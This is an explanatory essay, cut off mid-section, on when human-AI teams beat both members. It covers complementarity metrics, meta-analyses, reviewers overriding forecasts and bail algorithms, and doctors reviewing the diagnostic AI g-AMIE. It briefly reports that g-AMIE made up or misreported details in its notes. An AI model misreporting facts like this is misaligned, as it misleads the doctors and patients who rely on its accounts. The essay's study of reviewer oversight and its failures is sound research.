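# Human-AI collaboration beyond AI advice: review, escalation, routing, and when the team outperforms both members

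## What is complementary team performance, and which arrangements could reach it?

In a human-AI team, a person and an AI system contribute to the same piece of work. For example, a radiologist and an image classifier may read the same scans, or a moderator and a language model may work through the same queue of reported posts. Researchers in computer science, medicine and management have run several hundred experiments on such teams. Most of this research is on AI advice, where the AI makes a recommendation and a person makes every decision.

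In other arrangements, a person can check answers the AI has already produced, or the person can decide first and the AI comes in only under certain conditions. An organisation can also have the AI decide some cases and people decide the rest, or it can collect separate answers from both and combine them using a fixed rule.

The hope behind all of these is that two imperfect judges who go wrong on different cases can cover for each other. When that works, the team shows complementary team performance: it makes fewer or less costly errors than the human alone and than the AI alone. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, write this as a condition on losses. A loss function gives each decision a number, zero for a perfect answer and more for a worse one. Averaging over all the cases yields a loss for the human working alone, for the AI working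 alone and for the team, and the team is complementary when

$$L_{team} < \min(L_{human}, L_{AI})$$

The loss can be a count of errors, the average error in dollars, or a weighted total that counts an overlooked tumour more heavily than a false alarm. A team can make more errors than the AI and still have a lower weighted loss. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, make this point about radiology and bail decisions, where people may be worth including because they remove a few very serious errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average.

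Beating the human alone is much easier than beating both members, and many papers showed only that. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reviewed eight studies in which AI explanations had improved people's results and found complementary performance in none of them. In a nutrition-prediction task, for example, people scored 46% alone and 74% with the AI's help, but the AI scored 75% alone. Vaccaro and colleagues use "human augmentation" for a team that beats the human alone and "human-AI synergy" for one that beats both, which is the same as complementary team performance. Augmentation is still the sensible measure where law or ethics rule out letting an AI decide alone.

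### A thousand cases

Suppose a person and an AI each answer the same 1,000 yes/no questions without seeing the other's answers. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 700 | 100 | 800 |
| Human wrong | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Of 1,000 cases, the human gets 80% right and the AI 85%. Both are right in 700. Only the human is right in 100 cases (10%), and this share is the opportunity, or what a person could add to the AI. Only the AI is right in another 150 (15%), and this share is the risk, since a person with the power to overrule the AI could turn any of these right answers into a wrong one. A perfect selector, an imaginary rule that picks the right answer whenever either party has it, would get 700 + 100 + 150 = 950 cases right, or 95%. No real team has such a rule, but 95% is the highest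 score possible when choosing between the two answers.

On a yes/no question, the human and the AI give the same answer when both are wrong. So they disagree only when exactly one of them is right, which happens in 250 cases. If the team keeps every shared answer and settles a fraction $s$ of the disagreements correctly, it gets $700 + 250s$ cases right. Always siding with the AI gives $s = 0.6$ and a score of 85%, the same as the AI alone. To beat the AI, the team has to settle more than 60% of the disagreements correctly.

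Tossing a coin at each disagreement gives 825 correct answers, or 82.5%. The team therefore beats the human alone without any skill at telling good AI answers from bad ones, but it does worse than the AI alone. If an experiment reports only augmentation, readers can't tell whether the team learned when to trust the AI or just flipped coins.

We can also tell very little from the two accuracy figures about how much a team could gain. If the human got every question wrong that the AI got wrong, with accuracies still at 80% and 85%, the opportunity would be zero. The perfect selector would score 85%, so no way of choosing between the answers could beat the AI alone. If the two never failed on the same question, the perfect selector would score 100%. If their errors were statistically independent, both would be wrong in 30 cases out of 1,000 (20% of 15%). In the invented set, both are wrong in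 50, so their errors are mildly correlated, meaning that they fall on the same cases somewhat more often than they would by chance.

Bansal and colleagues suspected that part of the problem in older studies was that the AI was often far more accurate than the people. This made it more likely that people would be wrong wherever the AI was wrong, and so unable to correct any of its errors. When they ran three tasks with 1,626 people, using material on which the AI and the participants were about equally accurate, the team outperformed both the human alone and the AI alone in every condition. A theoretical paper, *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), reaches a compatible result for AI advice. It divides the benefit of advice into the value of the knowledge the AI adds and a penalty for the person's faulty use of it. When the human and the AI know largely the same things,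 the penalty is large enough that advice is never the best option, and the best system switches directly from the human alone to the AI alone.

### Potential and realised effect

A yes-or-no verdict on whether a team is complementary hides how close it came. Hemmer and colleagues therefore measure two quantities. The complementarity potential is the loss of the better member working alone, in other words everything that a flawless team could still gain. The complementarity effect is the part of that potential which the team actually gains:

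$$\text{potential} = \min(L_{human}, L_{AI}), \qquad \text{effect} = \min(L_{human}, L_{AI}) - L_{team}$$

In their illustration of 25 cases, the AI errs on 13 and the human on 15, and both counts include 5 cases that both get wrong. The AI is the better member, so the potential is 13. A team that errs on 9 cases has an effect of 4, or 31% of the potential.

The potential has two parts. The human has the right answer in 8 of the AI's 13 failures, so a team could get those cases right by choosing the human's answer. Hemmer and colleagues call this the inherent potential. Neither member can solve the other 5 alone, so the team can get them right only by working out an answer that neither had. This is the collaborative potential. In their example, a radiologist reads a scan as showing a malignant tumour and an AI reads it as showing no cancer. If the radiologist learns which region of the image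 drove the AI's result and combines this with the patient's history, the two may arrive at the correct diagnosis, a benign tumour.

For any kind of loss, the inherent potential is the average, over all cases, of how much lower the weaker member's loss is than the stronger member's, counted as zero where it isn't lower. The collaborative potential is the average of the smaller of the two losses. In each case, these two amounts add up to the stronger member's loss, so their averages always sum to the total potential, which is the stronger member's average loss.

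The effect splits in the same way. The team of 25 cases gains 3 of the 8 inherent cases. It also solves 3 of the 5 cases that both members had missed, but gets 2 wrong that the AI alone had right. Hemmer and colleagues subtract those 2 from the collaborative part, so the collaborative effect is 3 − 2 = 1. A negative collaborative effect in their results may therefore mean that the team solved some cases both members had missed, but lost more right answers than it gained this way.

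For the 1,000 cases, the potential is 150, of which 100 is inherent and 50 is collaborative. The collaborative part is harder to achieve here than in the tumour example, where the radiologist and the AI gave different wrong answers and their disagreement was a warning. When both members are wrong on a yes/no question, they have given the same answer and nothing in it signals the error, so the team would need new evidence or a change of mind. Suppose a person reviews the AI's answers, corrects 60 of the 100 repairable errors and changes 30 right answers to wrong ones. The team then gets 880 cases right, or 88%, which is complementary team performance with an effect of 30 out of a potential of 150.

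### Why the two err on different cases

Hemmer and colleagues trace the differences between human and AI answers to information asymmetry and capability asymmetry. Information asymmetry means that the human and the AI have different inputs. A radiologist can talk to the patient, for example, while a driving-assistance system may have lidar readings that the driver never sees. Capability asymmetry means that they process the same inputs differently. An AI model may pick up small variations in an image that people miss, and people may bring causal knowledge that was not in the model's training data.

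They tested each source in a separate online experiment. In both, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer, so both experiments concern AI advice.

In the first, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses. The AI used tabular data such as the address, floor area and number of bedrooms, and missed the listing price by $163,080 on average. Some participants saw only the same data, while others also saw a photograph of the house, which the AI did not have. For people working alone, the photograph cut the average error from $251,282 to $200,510. Teams with the photograph missed by $148,009, reliably less than the AI alone, while the $160,095 error of teams without it was not reliably different from the AI's. The photograph raised the inherent potential, and participants who had it also realised a larger share of that potential (45% against 34%), so they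 seem to have had some sense of where the extra information mattered.

In the second experiment, 144 people in two groups classified 15 distorted images. Each group worked with a different AI, and both AIs erred on 27% of the images. One had ordinary training, while the other, the complementary AI, had extra training on human answers that made it more likely to be right on images people find hard. People alone erred on about 30% of the images in both groups. Teams erred on 25% with the ordinary AI and 15% with the complementary AI.

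That is a very large difference for two AI systems of equal accuracy, but Hemmer and colleagues picked the 15 images so that the systems would tie. On the full set of test images, the complementary AI had the higher error rate, 34% against 27%. The experiment therefore shows how much a team can gain when the person and the AI make errors on different cases, but not whether that gain would outweigh the accuracy lost by training the AI this way. In both experiments the collaborative effect was negative on average, meaning that people also discarded good answers, though the inherent gains more than made up for it. Hemmer and colleagues add that results may differ when the person and the AI divide the cases, or when the person does not see the AI's answer beforehand.

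### What the experiments show on average

The widest evidence on such teams is the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. They collected every experiment they could find from January 2020 to June 2023 that reported the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, which gave 106 experiments and 370 effects. They put the results on a common scale with Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

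On average, the teams in these experiments did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

An average over such different experiments can mislead, though. Nearly 98% of the variation between the results reflects something other than sampling error. Of the 315 effects from decision tasks scored by accuracy, 140 were positive, meaning that the team outscored both of its members. The result depended mainly on which member was better alone. The team beat both members when the human was stronger (g = 0.46) but fell short of the AI when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

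In one study in the collection, Cabrera, Perer and Hong used the same design on several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. At classifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Malone's explanation, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. This fits the arithmetic of the disagreements above, but it remains a hypothesis because skill was not randomly assigned.

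The type of task mattered too. Decision tasks, in which people chose among set options or gave a number, showed losses (g = −0.27). Creation tasks, such as writing or making images, showed a gain (g = 0.19), but it was based on only 34 effects and is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation did not significantly change how the team compared with its better member.

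In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the poor average result mostly reflects AI advice rather than other arrangements. Only 3 of the 106 experiments, with 4 effects between them, fixed a division of labour in advance. Their pooled effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a sizeable loss or a large gain.

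Even those three have little in common. In one, physical therapists gave an AI feedback on the features it used, and the AI then assessed the patient. Together they reached 93% accuracy, compared with 75% for the therapists and 87% for the AI. In another, people edited summaries of posts that an AI had drafted. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's own (4.7) but worse than those people wrote from scratch (5.8). Only the third, from Hemmer's group in 2023, divided whole cases between people and an AI. The model kept an image if its own confidence was higher than the confidence it predicted for a human, and passed the rest to people. This team scored 84%, compared with 67% for people and 75% for the AI. The result is promising, but one experiment is not enough to support a general claim about dividing cases.

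*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is an automated successor by the same researchers that covers generative AI. They used AI agents to search the literature, screen papers and extract the figures, which gave 1,955 effects from 420 papers. As in the earlier analysis, teams did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better member alone (g = −0.35). The yearly averages in the older collection rose from −0.56 for 2020 to 0.11 for 2023, but that rise has not continued with generative AI, at least in the experiments that allow the comparison.

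Only 54 of the 451 experiments that compared the team with humans also measured the AI alone, and dropping 8 outliers from those 54 shrinks the loss to −0.20. Experiments that divided some of the labour between human and AI tended to have better results against the stronger member (p = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues treat that finding as exploratory because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and because experiments with divided work may differ in other ways. They also checked the agents' work by hand on only 30 papers at each stage, so errors in the extraction are possible.

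### Four questions that separate the arrangements

*Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* (2019) sorts human-AI arrangements into four levels: full automation, the AI leading with human help, the human leading with AI help, and no AI. *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes full delegation to the AI, sequences in which one party's decision feeds into the other's, and the aggregation of separate decisions. Both schemes are useful, but they group together some arrangements that differ in important ways. An AI that "leads" might have a person check all of its answers, or it might call on a person only for the hard cases. When a person checks every answer, the danger is over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong answer that the person would have got right unaided. When a person sees only the hard cases, nobody looks at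 the cases on which the AI is confidently wrong.

Four questions pull these apart. Who handles the case first? Who sees whose answer? What triggers a second look? And whose answer stands?

| Arrangement | Handles the case first | Sees the other's answer | Trigger for a second look | Answer that stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice | Either | The person | None; the person decides every case | The person's |
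| AI-first review | The AI | The person | None; the person checks every case | The AI's, unless the person changes it |
| Human-first escalation | The person | Varies with the design | Doubt, disagreement or a challenge | The person's, unless the second look overturns it |
| Routing by deferral | The AI, or a rule built on its output | Usually neither | The AI or the rule hands the case over | The AI's on the cases it keeps, the person's on the rest |
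| Routing by delegation | The person | Usually neither | The person hands the case over | The person's on the cases they keep, the AI's on the rest |
| Fixed combination rule | Both, separately | Neither | None | The result of the rule |

The arrangements are not always easy to tell apart. AI advice and AI-first review both show a person the AI's answer, and on a simple yes/no question they can look identical on the screen. The difference is that if the person does nothing, the AI's answer takes effect under AI-first review, whereas under AI advice no decision has been made.

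The labels "AI-first" and "human-first" have no settled meaning in the literature. In studies of advice, they often describe only when a person sees the AI's recommendation. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) uses "AI-first" for showing the recommendation at the start and "human-first" for asking the person to make a provisional decision before seeing it. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compares the same two orders in radiology. The person makes the final decision in both orders, so both count as AI advice in the table above. In *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), by contrast, participants in the "AI-First" condition were told to rely on an assistant as much as possible. A result about "AI-first" teams from one of these studies may therefore not apply to another.

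On the 1,000 cases, AI-first review starts from the AI's 850 correct answers, so the team outperforms the AI if the reviewer fixes more wrong answers than they introduce. Human-first escalation starts from the person's 800 correct answers, so the second looks must add a net gain of more than 50 before the team outperforms the AI.

Routing sends each case to either the person or the AI, so nobody chooses between two visible answers. For the team to beat the AI, the person's pile has to contain more cases that only the human gets right than cases that only the AI gets right. The whole set has 100 of the first kind and 150 of the second, so a pile drawn at random makes the team worse than the AI. A pile with 60 of the first kind and 30 of the second would bring the team to 88%, the same score as the reviewer who corrected 60 answers and spoiled 30, and the person would not have to look at the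 cases outside the pile.

A fixed rule that uses only a yes/no answer from each party can distinguish between disagreements only by whether the human or the AI answered yes. This is little basis for choosing between the answers unless they come with some measure of confidence.

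## When does human review improve AI output?

In AI-first review, the AI produces an answer or a draft for each case, and a person checks it and makes any changes before it takes effect. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe how algorithms price the vast majority of products at Zalando, a large European online retailer, while managers monitor the prices and can override them.

Human review affects the accuracy of AI output only when the reviewer changes answers. It improves accuracy if the reviewer fixes more errors than they introduce. Both numbers depend on the reviewer and on how many of the AI's answers were right and wrong to begin with.

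### The catch-and-spoil condition

Let $e$ be the AI's error rate. The reviewer corrects a share $c$ of the AI's errors (the catch rate) and changes a share $s$ of its right answers into wrong ones (the spoil rate). The AI alone gets $1-e$ of the cases right. Review adds the caught errors and takes away the spoiled answers:

$$\text{team accuracy} = (1-e) + ec - (1-e)s$$

The team therefore beats the AI only when

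$$ec > (1-e)s$$

For human review to improve AI output, the AI's error rate times the share of errors the reviewer corrects has to exceed its success rate times the share of right answers the reviewer spoils. A doctor who notices that the AI's diagnosis is wrong but replaces it with a different wrong diagnosis has not corrected the error.

Complementary team performance also requires the team to beat the human alone. This second requirement matters only when the human is better than the AI, because otherwise any team that beats the AI also beats the human. For example, a person who would score 80% alone might review the output of an AI that scores 60% and raise the score to 75%. The review improves the AI's output, but the person would have done better working alone.

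In the invented set of 1,000 cases, suppose the reviewer catches 60 of the AI's 150 errors and spoils 20 of its 850 right answers. The catch rate is 40% and the spoil rate is about 2.4%. The team gets 850 + 60 − 20 = 890 cases right, more than the AI alone (850) or the human alone (800). The 40% catch rate should be compared with the person's accuracy alone on those 150 cases, which was only 100 right, or about 67%.

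If the same reviewer checks a better AI, one that errs on only 30 of the 1,000 cases, review lowers the score. At the same rates as before, the reviewer corrects about 12 errors but makes about 23 of the 970 right answers wrong, so the score falls from 970 to about 959. This happens because there are far fewer errors to catch and more right answers to get wrong. The team still beats the unaided human by a wide margin.

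Rearranging the condition shows how demanding the job becomes as the AI improves:

$$\frac{c}{s} > \frac{1-e}{e}$$

The right-hand side is the number of right answers the AI gives for each wrong one. With 150 errors in 1,000 answers, that number is 5.7, so the reviewer has to be at least 5.7 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. This reviewer is 17 times as likely, which is enough. With 30 errors in 1,000, the requirement rises to 32, and this reviewer falls short. The break-even point for this reviewer is an AI error rate of about 5.6%. Below that, the organisation gets more right answers by using the AI's output unchanged.

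For yes/no questions, a simpler test is whether more than half of the reviewer's changes are right. The reviewer gets 60 of 80 changes right (75%) with the weaker AI and 12 of 35 (34%) with the stronger one.

I've held the two rates fixed here, but in practice they would probably move.

The errors a better AI still makes are likely to be harder, and reviewers who rarely see an error may stop looking closely. The arithmetic also weights all errors equally. If some errors are more harmful than others, reviewing the better AI's output can still be worthwhile if the average error caught would do more than about 1.9 times as much harm as the average error the reviewer introduces.

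### Overriding sales forecasts and stock tools

Companies had staff review software's sales forecasts long before modern AI. The software uses simple statistics on past sales to predict how many units of each product will sell. Staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales then meet to review the predictions and change some of them, usually because they know about something that isn't in the software's data, such as a coming promotion.

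Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, collected 66,068 software-generated demand forecasts from a retailer and three manufacturers, one each of pharmaceuticals, food and household products. They had the software's number, the final number and the actual sales for every forecast, so they could check whether each change made the forecast more accurate. The manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their monthly forecasts. The retailer changed 14% of its weekly forecasts in one product group and 8% in another.

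The direction of the changes strongly affected whether they helped. The table shows the average gap between forecast and actual sales, as a percentage of actual sales, with the most extreme values excluded.

| Forecasts that staff changed | Error of the software's forecast | Error after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% |
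| Retailer, raised | 32.1% | 64.9% |
| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% |

At both kinds of company, lowering a forecast reduced error and raising one increased it. Weighted by the number of changes, the average error on changed forecasts fell from roughly 37% to 34% after review at the manufacturers, but rose from roughly 36% to 49% at the retailer.

A forecast is rarely exactly right, so catching errors and spoiling correct answers become matters of degree. Moving a forecast in the wrong direction always makes it worse. Moving it in the right direction makes it better unless it overshoots the true figure by too much. If the software predicts 100 sales and the true figure is 110, raising the forecast to 115 halves the error, but raising it to 130 doubles it.

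When the retailer's staff raised forecasts, 50.6% of the changes went in the wrong direction, and another third went in the right direction but were too large. When they lowered forecasts, only 20.5% of the changes went in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues attributed the difference to optimism about sales. They also considered whether the staff were right to expect an increase but wrong about when it would come. But at the manufacturers, a third of the changes made in the period after a wrong-way change also went the wrong way, which is hard to explain by bad timing alone.

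Larger changes went in the right direction more often than smaller ones. Among the manufacturers' increases, 74% of the larger half and 55% of the smaller half did so. At the retailer, the figures were 61% and 36%. Fildes and colleagues treat the size of a change as a rough sign of how good the staff's information was, and conclude that people should leave the forecast alone when their information is weak. That seems sensible, though large changes can also go more badly wrong. The manufacturers' increases, for example, reduced the median error from 20.2% to 17.6% but raised the average error, because a minority of very bad increases outweighed the small improvement from the typical one.

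Human corrections can also look effective because the software was poor to begin with. At the retailer, repeating the last period's sales would have beaten both the software and the staff. On the forecasts that staff lowered, this method had an average error of 24.5%, against 40.9% for the software and 28.5% after the staff's changes. The retailer's successful corrections therefore recovered only part of the accuracy lost by using a poor system. There is stronger evidence that the manufacturers' staff had real knowledge, since their lowered forecasts had an error of 26.6%, where repeating the last figure would have given 41.4%.

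In the published version of the study, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) likewise report that upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, an article for forecasters, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) call the amount of adjustment excessive and ask whether accuracy would suffer if staff made half as many changes.

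These records cover the software alone and the team, but not the human alone, because the staff always started from the software's forecast. We can use them to determine when review improved on the software, but not whether the team was complementary.

Another weakness of forecasting records is that staff chose which forecasts to change, and nobody ran the review under controlled conditions. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran an experiment at a car replacement parts retailer where merchants could override a data-driven tool's decisions. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall.

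The merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining products. A likely reason is that a new product has little sales history for a tool to learn from, so the tool probably makes more errors, and the merchants' knowledge of the market makes them better placed to catch those errors. An old product's sales history already contains most of what matters. A company could therefore allow overrides only for growing products. The main comparison is between the tool's decisions and the merchants' overrides, so this study too measures the AI alone but not the human alone.

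### Which bail judges beat the algorithm

Reviewers also differ from one another. The best evidence of this comes from American bail judges, who decide whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until the case ends. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020.

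For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores, one for missing a court date and one for a new arrest. The algorithm adds up points for factors such as age, past convictions and pending charges, then recommends release or detention. This is strictly AI advice rather than review, but a judge who departs from the recommendation faces the same problem as a reviewer who changes an AI's answer. The judges departed from the recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

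Researchers can't directly count how often judges' overrides correct an algorithm's mistakes and how often they introduce new ones. If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm recommended releasing, that person can't miss a court date or commit a new crime outside jail, so nobody finds out whether the recommendation was right. Overrides can also reflect a judge's preferences. A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends may accept more risk without being any worse at telling who is risky.

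Angelova and colleagues dealt with the second problem by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime) there would have been if the city had instead released the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

To estimate that figure despite the missing outcomes, they used the fact that the court assigned judges to shifts in a way that was close to random. Different judges therefore saw similar defendants, but some released far more of them than others. The method has three steps:

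1. Take all defendants below some risk score. For each judge, find the share of them released and the misconduct rate among those released.
2. Fit a line through the 62 judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates the misconduct rate if everyone below that score went free.
3. Repeat this for other risk scores, to get the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at each judge's own release rate.

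At the same release rate, defendants' misconduct rate was on average 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than under the algorithm's. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The misconduct rate would apparently have been lower if the judges had detained nobody, since 15.9% of the defendants they released committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if every defendant had been released.

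The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They were similar to the other judges in demographics, politics and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and the defendants in those cases looked similar to the others' on the factors it used.

The better judges seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted each group's release decisions from the factors available to the original one. If judges make better decisions than this imitation of them, they must be adding something useful from elsewhere. The better judges did outperform their imitation, but the weaker judges did worse than theirs, which suggests that whatever the weaker judges added was mostly noise.

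Some of that noise is visible in the records. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk. They were also swayed by unrelated cases. After a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate fell by as much as about 12 percentage points, according to a graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). The better judges showed no such drop. In a survey, the weaker judges put more importance on demographic factors such as race, and the better ones on mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances.

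The judges generally decided from the written report, before the hearing, so the useful extra information was largely on paper already. A better algorithm might be able to use some of it too, which could shrink the good judges' advantage.

I would not lean too hard on the figure of 10%.

 

The standard error on the 90% estimate is 6.1 percentage points, so the true share of better judges could be anywhere from close to zero to about a fifth. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the better ones reliably, which makes it hard for a court to restrict overrides to them. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, also points to the small number of judges and calls the evidence on their use of extra information suggestive. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more certain, since it held under several ways of extending the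 line and several definitions of misconduct.

The study estimates how the algorithm would perform alone and does not measure how judges perform without it. Angelova and colleagues cite a similar pattern in hiring, where Hoffman, Kahn and Li found in 2018 that managers who more often overrode recommendations ended up with worse hires.

### Doctors signing off an AI's notes

Reviewers of language model output often have to check a whole document. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of review in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, using g-AMIE, a version of Google's conversational system for medical diagnosis, AMIE. g-AMIE interviews a patient by text chat. It has instructions not to give the patient a diagnosis or any personal medical advice, and a second program checks each message for such advice before it goes out.

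After the interview, g-AMIE writes a medical note with its proposed diagnoses and treatment plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care doctor then reads these alongside the full transcript, edits whatever they want, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The doctor can do this any time after the chat, so nobody has to supervise it live.

The study used 60 invented medical scenarios with actors playing the patients. Each actor went through the same scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians followed the same rule against giving advice as g-AMIE and wrote the same kind of note. Twenty doctors with more experience reviewed all the notes without knowing who or what had written them, and a separate group of doctors rated the notes before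 and after the reviewers' edits.

With g-AMIE and a reviewing doctor, raters judged the overall quality favourably in 68.3% of scenarios, compared with 35.0% when an early-career doctor had done the interview and 43.3% when a nurse practitioner or physician assistant had. The top diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% and 63.3% respectively, though an automated rater scored the diagnoses.

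But the reviewers' edits contributed little to that lead. They improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 scenarios (6.7%) and reduced it in 13 (21.7%). When the same pool of reviewers edited notes by the human clinicians, they improved the diagnoses in 20% of scenarios for the early-career doctors and 16.7% for the other group, and the quality of those diagnoses tended to rise. We would expect this from the catch-and-spoil condition, because a better first draft leaves less to correct.

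The edits in the 13 worsened scenarios would not necessarily have led to worse care. Raters scored how appropriate each list of possible diagnoses was, and reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting its reasons for the diagnoses. A rater could mark that down even if the diagnosis stayed the same. Vedadi and colleagues also suggest that reviewers and raters had different purposes, since a doctor may edit a note for billing or for the next clinician. Overall, the edits produced no statistically significant improvement in the appropriateness of the diagnoses or treatment plans.

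Across all the groups, reviewers reported a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections they checked. They also consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up or misreported, according to Vedadi and colleagues' reading of the edits. In one case, g-AMIE had missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. Errors like this could be reason enough for review, but 60 scenarios are too few to show how often they happen.

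Reviewing also took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. However, doctors described the work as hard, and g-AMIE's long notes took slightly longer to review than the clinicians' notes.

Vedadi and colleagues measured the AI alone by having raters score its notes before anyone edited them, but they did not measure doctors working in their normal way. The clinicians in the comparison had to hold back advice they would usually give and work in a text format for which they had no specific training. Vedadi and colleagues say that the study probably underestimates these clinicians. The team's lead over them is therefore not evidence that the team would beat an ordinary consultation.

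Li, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE with real patients, but in a different role. AMIE took patients' histories before a visit and presented possible diagnoses for them to discuss at the appointment. The feasibility study had a single group of patients, and people monitored the conversations for safety as they happened. According to a summary by ReachMD, a medical education outlet, the final diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and in its top three in 75%. Blinded raters judged AMIE's and the primary care providers' lists of diagnoses similar in overall quality and their treatment plans similarly safe, but found the providers' plans more practical and cost-effective.

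These figures describe AMIE's own suggestions, not ones a doctor had corrected and approved, so they can't be used to calculate a catch or spoil rate. They also aren't a clean comparison of the AI alone with the human alone, because patients could bring AMIE's suggestions to the appointment. The suggestions may then have influenced the provider's assessment and even the final diagnosis, which the study used as the right answer.

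## Why do reviewers miss AI errors, and what helps?

In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors checked AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that the doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to correct the errors adequately. That suggests a catch rate of about 25–35%. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

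Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it properly. It can lead to over-reliance, but doctors sometimes make the same mistakes unaided, so over-reliance may not explain every error missed in this study.

Too much trust in the AI only partly explains why reviewers miss its errors. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people gave an AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. The same people put in less effort when the AI was confident, so a reviewer could think poorly of an AI and still fail to check its answers closely.

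Reviewers may also run checks that can't find the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. The participants felt confident but missed defects that caused no obvious failure, because they ran generic checks and didn't look for evidence that would have exposed these defects.

### Rare errors

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues gave people an artificial baggage-screening task and varied how many of the images contained a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

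People may miss rare targets because they stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, or because they want stronger evidence before calling something a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attributed most of the misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

Adding reviewers may not solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, and a majority vote of seven students appeared to miss even more. If each person has less than an even chance of spotting a cancerous cell, a majority vote is more likely to miss it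 than one person alone.

In AI-first review, people look for the AI's errors. A more accurate AI makes those errors rarer, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Suppose the AI errs on 30 of the 1,000 invented cases, and rarity cuts the reviewer's catch rate from 40% to 20%. The reviewer would correct 6 errors, so review would help only if the reviewer changed no more than 5 of the 970 right answers to wrong ones.

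The reviewer might manage that, because rarity also tends to reduce false alarms. Epping and colleagues found that students mistook fewer healthy cells for cancerous ones when cancerous cells were rare. Review could then meet the catch-and-spoil condition from the previous section even with a very low catch rate, because the reviewer hardly changes anything. This extrapolates from visual search, though, and a reviewer checking a legal brief or code may behave differently.

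### Why a better AI makes checking less rewarding

Even a reviewer who could find the errors may have little reason to try. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon describe a "human-AI contracting paradox", in which a firm has to pay people more to keep checking an AI as the AI becomes more reliable. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalizes their model.

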